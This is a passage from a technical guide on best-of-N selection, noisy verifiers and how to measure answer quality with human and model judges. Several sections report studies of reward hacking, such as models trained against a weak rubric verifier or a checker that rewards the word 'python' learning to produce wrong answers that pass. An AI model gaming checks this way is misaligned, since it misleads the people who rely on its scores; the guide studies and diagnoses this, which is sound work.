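
N F / (1 + N F).

With F = 0.15, this gives 23% for N = 2, 34% for N = 3.5 and 49% for N = 6.5, close to the mathematicians' figures. An F of 0.15 would mean about one faulty solution in seven still ends with the reference answer. The match is only a rough guide, because some problems had more than one passing solution and real problems are not spread evenly across difficulty levels.

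Only one mathematician judged each solution, so the figures do not show how often they would have disagreed. Whether a solution counts as wrong also depends on what it is for. The instructions for the language models required sound reasoning as well as a correct conclusion. One passing solution calculated 1/(√2 − 1) as roughly 2.42, continued into meaningless text, and then gave 2.414 as its final answer. Someone who needs only the number could use that answer, but nobody could learn the method from the solution.

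*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic and manual grading as the number of samples grew. Human graders marked a solution as a false positive if its final answer was right but it skipped essential steps, misused a theorem, made a significant calculation error or misread the problem. The problems came from MATH, the AIME school competition and an olympiad-level collection.

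Accuracy generally rose with N under both automatic and manual grading, but manual accuracy stayed lower throughout. Harder problem sets had a higher share of false positives. On the AIME problems, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B had a higher share than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller model specialised in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's more frequent reasoning jumps and logical errors.

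Automatic grading inflated pass@N the most, because one lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. Suppose a model never truly solves a problem but reaches the right number by luck once in 100 attempts. At N = 256, automatic pass@N would count the problem as solved 92% of the time.

This inflation also makes the selection gap look too large. On the AIME problems, pass@N was far above best-of-N accuracy under automatic grading, but the difference was smaller under manual grading. Part of the apparent gap came from lucky answers that a good scorer should not select. Wang and colleagues did not test the latest models that reason at length, and with limited resources they manually graded only small sets of problems, such as 100 from MATH.

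### Training on accepted answers

The accuracy formula also applies to data that a developer has filtered with an imperfect check. For the prompt with p = 0.05, 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. A model that learned to imitate the accepted answers perfectly would still be right 72% of the time, up from 5%. Repeating the process with the same check would not improve accuracy further, because all of the new model's answers would already pass.

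Sampling more answers per prompt brings in harder problems, but also more wrong answers. Rao and colleagues tested both effects over four rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote N solutions to each of 40,000 questions. The researchers then paired a solution that passed with one that failed, and trained the model to prefer the one that passed.

When N in training increased from 2 to 16, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.7% to 57.8%.

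The team then replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", so the check rewarded a wrong answer to those questions. With N = 16, the Llama model produced a solution that matched the false reference in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% for N = 2. But the final accuracy was higher with N = 16 (19.1%) than with N = 2 (12.7%). Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result at N = 2 to a shortage of usable training pairs. In this experiment, that shortage was a bigger problem than the additional wrong answers accepted at N = 16.

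### Reinforcement learning with a noisy check

Reinforcement learning applies the check repeatedly as the model changes. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to the rewards while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in some groups of answers. Average performance was within one percentage point of error-free training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, about two points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These figures are uncertain because the evaluation used only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

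GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group reverses the training update from that group. If this happens with probability q, the average update is 1 − 2q times its normal size. At q = 0.3, the average update keeps its direction and 40% of its size, and at q = 0.5 it is zero. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a mistake on one pass through the data did not carry over to the next.

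Errors on individual answers did more damage. When the team independently reversed the results of 10% of answers, the best average reward was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for error-free training. Such errors can change which answers in a group look better.

They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best reward on the real tests was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, even though the small judge's own scores kept rising. They ran each judge only once.

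### A weak verifier's gains reverse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied open-ended questions in medicine and science. A rubric listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and a language model acting as verifier decided which criteria the answer met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger language models independently checked the results.

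The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement over the original model. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving and finished at 0.316.

To find out what the models were learning, the team measured what share of the criteria that the training verifier marked as newly met were rejected by the whole panel. In the medical run with the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak verifier often gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, or when it discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

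The difference between the verifiers looked smaller before training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, compared with about 5% for the strong one in both subjects. During training, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one.

A verifier that applies a rubric accurately can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with the strong verifier, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to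 checking claims or penalising unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar but weaker imbalance in HealthBench, so the higher HealthBench score does not prove that the answers were better overall. They trained only one model per setting, and the panel consisted of language models, not people.

### Random and exploitable errors

The studies by Plesner and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues differ in task and scoring, but the kind of error probably explains much of the contrast between their results. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, errors were equally likely however an answer was written. GPT-4o-mini's errors followed patterns in the answers that the model being trained could learn to produce.

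With random errors, a correct answer earns an average reward of T and a wrong one earns F. Training pushes the model in the right direction as long as T is larger than F. The accuracy of selection also depends on how rare correct answers are. If a check passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 5% of the time, only 14% of accepted answers are correct. The same check still gives correct answers an average reward 0.6 higher than wrong ones, which helps explain why random errors hurt selection more than training in Hou's experiment.

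Training tolerates only a limited rate of random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Errors that a model can trigger can do more damage, even if they are rare at first. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with simple arithmetic problems, in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. A similar trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because it did not give wrong answers enough of an advantage.

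F, the share of the generator's wrong answers that pass, therefore depends on the generator as well as the check. If the generator doesn't change, F stays the same for each prompt, however many answers a developer samples and filters. F rises if training teaches the generator to make wrong answers that pass. Reinforcement learning can raise it with every step. Repeated filtering and retraining can also raise it, because each round starts from a model that learned from the previous round's accepted errors.

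*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when this feedback makes a model worse. Training makes accepted answers more common, which by itself raises the number of correct answers, but it can also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The model gives fewer correct answers when the second effect outweighs the first.

In one of their simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The initial error rate can therefore affect whether training with a fixed check helps, harms, or helps only for a while.

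They then trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, using a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples, of which 30% were correct and 30% were wrong but would pass. After reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers passed and only 2.2% were correct.

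Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect such errors from the check's results alone. The check gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong ones that pass, so the training records would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting the errors requires other information about which answers are correct.

In the digit task, the team supplied this information by checking during training whether accepted answers were actually correct. They used the results to steer the model away from wrong answers that passed. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of them. These checks were always right, which would be harder to achieve with human judges on open-ended questions.

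## Measuring the curve with human and other held-out judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so measuring a held-out judge curve for them requires people, or a substitute for people, to rate the selected answers. Because human ratings are slow to collect, expensive and inconsistent, most human studies of best-of-N compare only two values of N and cannot reveal a turning point between them.

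### Studies in which people rated the selected answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an early human-rated curve. A 1.3-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and each of four scorers chose the best of N summaries of a post, with N up to 2,048. Hired labellers then said whether they preferred the chosen summary to the one the post's author had written. Three of the scorers were reward models, and the fourth was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. With ROUGE, the rate at which labellers preferred the chosen summary peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then seemed to fall faster.

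The clearest drop in quality in that project came from reinforcement learning. Light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually summaries with higher reward-model scores were less preferred by people. One of the trained models had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, while best-of-2,048 reaches only 6.6. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

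For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues compared single answers with the best of 64 from the same generator. People preferred the best of 64 in 68% of comparisons.

More recent studies cover other kinds of output. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used five sizes of Qwen2.5 to translate English into Japanese. A small model that estimates translation quality chose among the candidates, and four bilingual annotators rated the results. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports a test in which nine professional writers ranked three versions of a text: a language model's first draft, a random edit of it, and whichever of 20 edits a reward model for writing scored highest. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) generated images from text prompts with three image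 models. The reward model ImageReward picked one of every four images, and 249 online annotators judged whether the images matched their prompts.

| Study | N | Human ratings | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 1 and 1,024 | 50 passages per model size and N, four annotators each | Average rating rose for all five sizes, by 5 to 23 points out of 100 |
| *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | 1 and 20 | 100 sets of three texts, three writers each | Average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for a random edit |
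| Guimarães and Perona | 1 and 4 | 553 images per model and method, three annotators each | Share of matching images rose by 4 to 16 points |

Selection helped in every case, but none of the three studies collected human ratings at an intermediate N. In the translation study, two automatic measures of word overlap peaked at around N = 16 to 32 and then declined slightly. Human raters judged translations at N = 1,024 to be better than single draws, but they did not rate translations at N = 32, which may have been better still.

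The smallest gain in the image study was from 78.7% to 83.1%. If we treat the two sets of 553 images as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from just below zero to 9 points.

Annotators and ImageReward disagreed on images from one of the models, Stable Diffusion v1.5. A search method called DSearch used the same amount of computation as best-of-4 and found images that ImageReward scored higher (0.78 against 0.66). However, annotators judged 51% of the DSearch images to match the prompt, compared with 59% for best-of-4.

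### Reusing one stored set of answers

Nakano and colleagues describe an estimator that produces the whole curve from one stored set of answers, which avoids the waste of drawing new ones for every N. The system generates M answers to a prompt, the judge rates them, and the developer sorts them by the scorer's score, from position 1 (lowest) to position M (highest).

Now imagine running best-of-N on N of these answers, picked at random. The answer in position i wins if it is in the sample and the other N − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 positions below it. Of the C(M, N) possible samples, C(i − 1, N − 1) meet this condition. The estimate for the prompt is therefore a weighted average of the judge's ratings, in which the answer in position i has weight

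C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N).

For the four answers to the tax question, sorted from lowest to highest score, the expert's ratings were 3, 6, 8 and 4. At N = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives an expected rating of 5.67. Averaging these estimates over many prompts gives the curve's point at N = 2.

The estimator is unbiased for every N up to M, but it relies on fewer answers as N approaches M. The top-scoring answer has weight N/M. The table shows the effect for 1,000 stored answers. The effective number of answers, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision.

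| N | Weight of the top-scoring answer | Effective number of answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 190 |
| 100 | 10% | 19 |
| 500 | 50% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

At N = 1,000, each prompt contributes a single rating. That is enough with 500 prompts, but with 30, a few unlucky ratings can shift the end of the curve. Storing four times as many answers as the largest N of interest raises the effective number of ratings per prompt at that N from one to about seven.

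The errors at different points on such a curve are also correlated, because each point is a different weighted average of the same ratings. If the judge underrates the top-scoring answer to a prompt, the estimate falls at every large N. Even if the errors in individual ratings are independent, the errors at N = 500 and N = 1,000 have a correlation of about 0.87. A smooth decline over ten neighbouring values of N may therefore come from a single chance error in the ratings.

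Repeated random draws from a stored set have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues stored 1,024 translations of each passage and sampled from them five times at each N. At N = 1,024, any sample drawn without repeats contains the whole set, so agreement among the five samples doesn't show how much the result would vary with newly generated translations.

### How many prompts are needed to detect a fall

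Suppose that people mark each returned answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and that the true shares of acceptable answers are p₁ at one N and p₂ at a larger one. If the developer uses different prompts for the two values of N, the number of prompts needed for each is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and 5% significance, which means the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a fall from 79% to 71% requires about 450 prompts at each N, while detecting a fall from 80% to 78% requires about 6,500.

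Using the same prompts at both values of N usually reduces these numbers, because hard prompts then lower both results equally. Let b be the share of prompts for which only the answer at the smaller N is acceptable, and c the share for which only the answer at the larger N is. The fall is b − c, and the number of prompts needed is about

7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

If b is 14% and c is 6%, the fall is again eight points, but 240 prompts are enough. With two ratings per prompt, the test takes 480 ratings instead of about 900.

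The developer can save more ratings by using the first 32 of the 64 answers as the smaller sample. The verifier's top-scored answer out of 64 is among the first 32 half the time, and in those cases N = 32 and N = 64 return the same answer. That answer needs only one rating, and the prompt adds no noise to the measured difference between N = 32 and N = 64.

The confidence interval for the difference is the one that matters, not the intervals around each point. In a test with 300 prompts and the shares above, the separate 95% intervals would be 74% to 84% at the smaller N and 66% to 76% at the larger one. Although these overlap, the interval for the paired difference would run from a fall of 3 points to a fall of 13, which is fairly strong evidence of a fall.

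For curves from the estimator, or prompts with several ratings each, the developer can calculate the interval with a bootstrap. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's answers and ratings together, and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual ratings would treat five ratings of one prompt's answers as if they came from five prompts, making the interval too narrow.

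A developer who picks the highest point on the curve and tests for a fall from there will tend to overestimate the fall, because that point is probably high partly by luck. To avoid this, the developer can locate the peak with half of the prompts and test for the fall with the other half.

Raters can also compare the two answers directly. If they prefer the larger-N answer 45% of the time, a test needs about 780 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split. At 40%, it needs about 190. Stiennon and colleagues trained their last reward models on data that included 602 comparisons between reference summaries and one scorer's choices at N = 128, but only 52 at N = 512. With 52 comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

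However, a preference rate can hide a fall in average quality. A larger N might produce slightly better answers to most prompts and much worse answers to a few, and people would still prefer its answers most of the time.

### Blinding and changing standards

Raters should not know which N or scorer produced an answer, and they should see the answers in random order. Someone who knows that an answer beat 999 others may expect it to be good. Blinding is harder when the answers come from different sources. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they removed the citations and hired new raters who had not seen their detailed instructions. They acknowledged that the writing style could still reveal the source. Blinding is easier when the same generator produces the answers at both values of N, although a scorer that favours long answers will make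 the larger N recognisable.

Raters' standards can also change over time. If they rate the answers for N = 1 in March and those for N = 100 in June, and become stricter in between, the curve will fall even if quality has not changed. Mixing all values of N in every batch prevents this. Stiennon and colleagues checked for changes in their labellers by including comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches. A change in the preference rate would have indicated a change in the labellers, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

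### Rating more of the top-ranked answers

Rating all 1,000 stored answers to each of 500 prompts would take half a million ratings. The developer can rate far fewer by choosing answers according to their rank. The winner's rank u has density N u^(N−1), so a fraction b^N − a^N of winners rank between a and b.

| Rank by score | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 0% |
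| 90th to 99th percentile | 9% | 56% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 0.9% | 9% | 54% | 37% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Suppose the developer can collect 1,600 ratings. A random selection of answers would include only one or two from the top 0.1%, where most of the winners at N = 1,000 come from. Rating 400 answers from each of the four bands avoids this shortage. To correct for the uneven selection, the developer divides the weight the estimator gives each answer by that answer's chance of being rated.

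With acceptable-or-not ratings on different prompts, this design keeps the margin of error to about 5 percentage points at N = 10, 100 and 1,000. Rating 1,600 randomly chosen answers instead could give a margin of about 6 points at N = 10, 17 at N = 100 and more than 50 at N = 1,000. The design reduces only the number of ratings needed, since the system must still generate and score at least 1,000 answers per prompt to find the top 0.1%.

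Ratings of ordinary answers can still show how the curve begins. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, predict the gain from mild selection as

A√K + BK,

where K is the KL divergence from the unselected answers. This has the same shape as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, but A and B come from ratings that people gave before any selection. A is √2 times the covariance of score and human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. B measures how the gain bends as selection gets stronger.

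In tests on summaries, translations and stories, Choi and colleagues calculated the constants from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Their predictions were more accurate than those of three simpler rules, including one that used A alone. But they tested values of K only up to 0.10, and even best-of-2 has a K of 0.19. They also caution that a negative B indicates diminishing returns and does not predict a fall in quality. A developer can therefore use the method to detect a scorer that favors worse answers, but not to find the point where quality starts to fall.

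### Disagreement and bias among human raters

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, the least proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time. Comparing two values of N also means comparing answers from the same model. More recently, Guimarães and Perona report 80.3% agreement on the simpler question of whether an image matches its prompt.

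Random disagreement between raters makes a fall in quality look smaller than it is. If raters err independently and equally often on every comparison, 72% agreement means each rater errs about 17% of the time. When the larger-N answer is truly better in 40% of comparisons, such raters will prefer it in about 43%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect the fall rises from 190 to about 440.

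A majority vote of three raters is more accurate than a single rater. Stiennon and colleagues found that it raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Under the assumptions above, the test would need about 270 prompts with three ratings each, or 810 ratings in all. If prompts are plentiful, collecting one rating on each of 440 prompts requires fewer ratings.

More ratings do not remove a bias that raters share, and a preference for length is the best-documented example. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often people would prefer their models' summaries if both summaries were equally long. This adjustment lowered the preference rate by about 5 percentage points, to around 65% for the larger model. It may overcorrect, because longer summaries can be better if they cover more of the post.

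The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. Labellers improved existing summaries, and the reward model and a separate group of people then compared each improved version with the original. When the improved version was longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time. When it was shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

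Answers can also seem more reliable than they are. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's citations make its answers look authoritative, and that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if they give a one-sided picture. They also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. If a scorer has learned from such raters, selection will favour convincing errors, and a curve measured with similar raters may rise while accuracy falls. Experts with enough time to check the claims are better judges here.

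### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of answers cheaply, but it may share the scorer's mistakes. With the earlier scorer that misranks only its top 1%, true quality is 0.49 at N = 100. If the judge made the same mistake and rated the answers in that top 1% as perfect, measured quality would be 0.99.

Tan and colleagues found a likely case of this in translations from English to Icelandic, a language with less training data. Many of the selected translations contained stretches of text in irrelevant languages such as Chinese. As N grew, the trained models that served as judges gave steadily higher ratings, but scores on BLEU and chrF++, two formulas that measure overlap with a human translation, fell substantially for every generator except the largest. The judges were different models from the scorer, yet they missed the same errors. The two formulas are cruder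 than the judges but have different weaknesses, and their falling scores revealed the problem.

A judge trained on separate data may still become unreliable at large N. Nakano and colleagues trained two reward models on different parts of their comparison data, then used the second to score the answers the first had selected. The second model predicted human preferences well up to N = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at much larger N, because selection would eventually favor answers that both models overrated.

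Language models' judgments can also differ from people's. On one set of paired human and AI texts in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, GPT-4o agreed with the reference preference only 7.5% of the time, far worse than guessing. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports that human and model judges mostly agreed on how to rank seven models, except for one with very wordy answers, which people rated lower.

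Using several judges from different developers reduces the influence of any one model's biases. Mahmoud and colleagues checked medical and scientific answers with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Measured against human graders, the models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to "criterion met" and "criterion not met" verdicts. Human graders agree with each other about as well on similar tasks.

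Even with that level of agreement, the judges' errors may be correlated with the scorer's. The weak and strong verifiers in the same study made very different numbers of mistakes, but the proportions of each type were almost identical. About a third of each verifier's mistakes came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. OpenAI developed both verifiers, so the mistakes of models from different companies may be less alike.

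A developer can check a model judge by having people rate some of the same answers at a small N and at a large one. If the judge overrates answers by the same amount at both, the measured curve is too high but has the right shape. If it overrates them more at the larger N, answer quality may be falling without the curve showing it. Rao and colleagues compared model judges with mathematicians and found that the models missed more wrong solutions on problems that had taken more attempts.

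## Telling a weak scorer from other causes of the fall

A fall in the held-out judge curve can come from the scorer, the judge, a change in sampling or a mistake in the evaluation code. A developer can separate these causes by using one stored set of answers for every N, which keeps the generator, prompts and settings the same.

For each answer, the developer should store the sampling settings, its place in the order of generation, the exact text the scorer received, the score and the judge's rating. If a fall seen in a live system does not reappear on the stored set, the likely cause is something that changed along with N, such as the temperature (how random the sampling is) or the mix of prompts.

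Hou describes two mistakes that can distort such curves. The first is using the wrong grader. In one set of training runs, the evaluation code reused the training reward, which checked only the format of the answers. The reported "accuracy" was near 100% for all 80 steps, which looked like a model exploiting its reward. The second mistake is mixing two ways of generating answers. Before training, the same model was right 42.3% of the time when it always took the most likely next token and 21.4% when it sampled at random. If a developer uses the first method for N = 1 and the second for larger N, the curve may start with a fall that the scorer didn't cause.

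### Step 1: plot four lines

The first plot shows four quantities against N:

- the scorer's average score for the answer it selects;
- the held-out judge curve;
- the oracle line;
- the judge's average rating of an answer chosen at random.

The scorer's line should never fall as N grows, so a fall points to a bug or to different answers at different N. The random line should be flat, because picking one of N answers at random is equivalent to drawing a single answer. If every N uses the whole stored set, the random line will be flat even if sampling changed partway through. Comparing the average ratings of the earliest and latest answers can reveal such a change.

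To compute the oracle line, the developer can use the same estimator as for the held-out judge curve but sort the answers by the judge's rating instead of the scorer's score. This requires a rating for every stored answer, so for open-ended questions a language model may have to supply most of the ratings.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, combines three of the lines into one number:

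recovery = (held-out judge curve − random line) / (oracle line − random line).

A recovery of 100% means the scorer always finds the best available answer, 0% means it does as well as random choice, and a negative value means it does worse. Like any percentage of the oracle line, recovery can fall while the returned answers improve, so it does not replace the curve.

### Noisy ratings inflate the oracle line

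The oracle line is the average of the highest ratings, and an answer can get the highest rating partly through luck. Suppose every answer is truly worth 60 points out of 100 and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are normally distributed, the measured oracle line rises steeply as N grows, even though the true line is flat at 60.

| N | True oracle line | Measured oracle line |
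|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 |
| 16 | 60 | 78 |
| 64 | 60 | 83 |
| 256 | 60 | 88 |

The held-out judge curve does not have this problem, because the scorer chooses the answer without seeing the judge's rating, and random rating errors average out over many prompts. In this example the judge curve would stay at 60. A developer would see the oracle line rise while the judge curve stayed flat, and might blame the scorer for missing better answers that do not exist.

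When answers do differ in quality, the inflation is smaller. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average amount by which the top rating overstates the chosen answer's true quality:

m √(V(1 − λ)).

Here m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, V is the variance of the rating errors, and λ is the reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true quality. The formula assumes quality and errors are both normally distributed.

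The fix is to choose the answer with one set of ratings and measure its quality with a fresh set. Suppose true quality averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and rating errors also have a standard deviation of 10. At N = 64, the highest rating averages 93. Fresh ratings of the chosen answers average only 77, because they don't repeat the errors that helped those answers get chosen. The best of the 64 answers by true quality averages 83.

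*Valuing Winners* (2026) treats two of these differences as separate definitions of the "winner's curse", the tendency of a selected option to look better than it is. The first is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option (93 − 83 in this example), and the second is the winning estimate minus the selected option's own true value (93 − 77). A fresh rating removes the second difference but does not show which answer was truly best.

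On average, the true oracle line therefore lies between the fresh ratings and the original ones. The original ratings are too high because of luck, and the fresh ratings are too low because the noisy judge sometimes chose the wrong answer. Averaging four ratings per answer before choosing narrows the range from 77–93 to 81–86.

Extra or fresh ratings help only with errors that differ between raters. If k raters have biases with correlation ρ, Arbuzov shows that averaging them reduces bias only as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent raters would. Twelve raters with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent raters. If re-rating is impossible, a statistical correction is an alternative. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes one that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows for correlated candidates.

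### Step 2: plot judged quality against score rank

The developer next ranks each prompt's answers by score, groups them into bands such as the bottom half and the top 1%, and plots the judge's average rating in each band. If the judge's average rating falls as N grows, it must also fall somewhere as the score rises, and the plot shows where and by how much.

Gui and colleagues compared the top eighth of the ranking with the average answer, which gives a quick summary of such a plot. The top eighth can be better than average even if quality peaks just below the top of the ranking and then falls.

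To guard against chance, they also split each task's prompts into halves. They used one half to decide whether to limit N and where to set the limit, tested that limit on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Their 65 combinations of task and reward model gave 130 tests. A limit brought a reliable gain in nine of them, eight of which involved programming. A drop that appears in only one half of the prompts is weak evidence against the scorer.

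When scores are tied, the code may always pick the first answer in the file. Giving each tied answer the average rating of all the answers in the tie avoids this. Ties can also explain why a scorer is uninformative among the highest-scoring answers. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs were tied. The highest-scoring answer was tied with at least one other in 99% of cases, and recovery was only 21%.

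A flat top may come from a coarse scoring scale even if the model can tell the answers apart. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 to pick the better answer instead of scoring each one separately raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Some pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates both figures, and the gain was not consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

### Step 3: select again with another scorer

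The developer now ranks the same answers with a different scorer. If the judge's ratings of the new scorer's choices keep rising as N grows, better answers were available and a scorer could find them. If those ratings also fall, the two scorers may share a weakness, or the judge's ratings may be wrong.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, used this method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A single model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote five programs per problem, and several scorers chose among them. Three runs produced a total of 2,888 sets of five programs.

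| Method of choosing | Correct programs | Wrong first program replaced by a correct one | Correct first program replaced by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.3% | – | – |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Language model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The model-written tests and the language model gave similar accuracy but had different faults. The language model often replaced correct programs with wrong ones. The model-written tests almost never did, but at least one program passed them in only 36% of cases. In the rest, the system returned the first program. A developer who counts how often a scorer replaces correct programs with wrong ones, and wrong programs with correct ones, can tell a scorer that makes harmful choices from one that rarely has evidence to choose. Hu cautions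 that the public tests may overlap with the official ones used for grading, so they are closer to a partial oracle than to a scorer available in practice.

The second scorer should not have been trained on the held-out judge's ratings, because its curve could then rise from imitating the judge's mistakes. A strong second scorer may also succeed because it can solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares verifiers on a fixed set of answers to questions about videos. The more accurately a verifier answered the questions without seeing the candidates, the less it gained from seeing them. When a scorer succeeds this way, it may be simpler to let it answer the questions itself.

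Scorers with known behaviour can help check the code. Ranking by the judge's own ratings should reproduce the oracle line, and random scores should reproduce the random line. Hou ran a similar check by reversing a share of a correct grader's verdicts on 16,384 stored answers. With 30% reversed, best-of-32 accuracy was 28.7%. With 50% reversed, the verdicts carry no information, and accuracy was 21.1%, close to the 20.9% without selection.

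Rerunning the original scorer with its input corrected is also worthwhile. Gui and colleagues gave the reward model Tulu-3 8B the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several formats. When it received the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy did not reliably fall. When it received only the answer, labelled as a message from the user, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower by N = 256. When they restored the usual format but replaced the question with a placeholder, the fall was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The missing question was therefore not enough to cause the 6-point fall, and the wrong message format probably contributed. A developer who saw only the faulty run might have replaced a usable reward model.

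### Step 4: have a second judge rate the selected answers

A second judge should rate the answers selected at the peak and at the largest N, without knowing which is which. This judge should differ from the first in ways that matter for the suspected error. If the first judge is a language model, for example, the second could be a subject expert or a program that checks the facts.

If both judges find a fall, a fault in the first judge is less likely to explain it. The second set of ratings also guards against ratings at the apparent peak that were high by chance, but it cannot correct for an unusual sample of prompts.

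If only one judge finds a fall, that judge may be wrong, or the judges may value different things. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests both decisions made under rules and the justifications for them, notes that each target has its own oracle line and that the same answer need not be best on both. A scorer trained to find correct decisions could therefore select answers with worse justifications as N grows, even if it selects correct decisions reliably.

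To tell these cases apart, the developer can ask both judges to rate each relevant quality separately, such as correctness, completeness and clarity. If the judges agree on these ratings but weight the qualities differently, neither is wrong, and the developer must decide what the system should optimise. If they disagree about a fact, a more thorough check of a few dozen answers can show which judge is wrong.

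### Step 5: split the results by prompt type and difficulty

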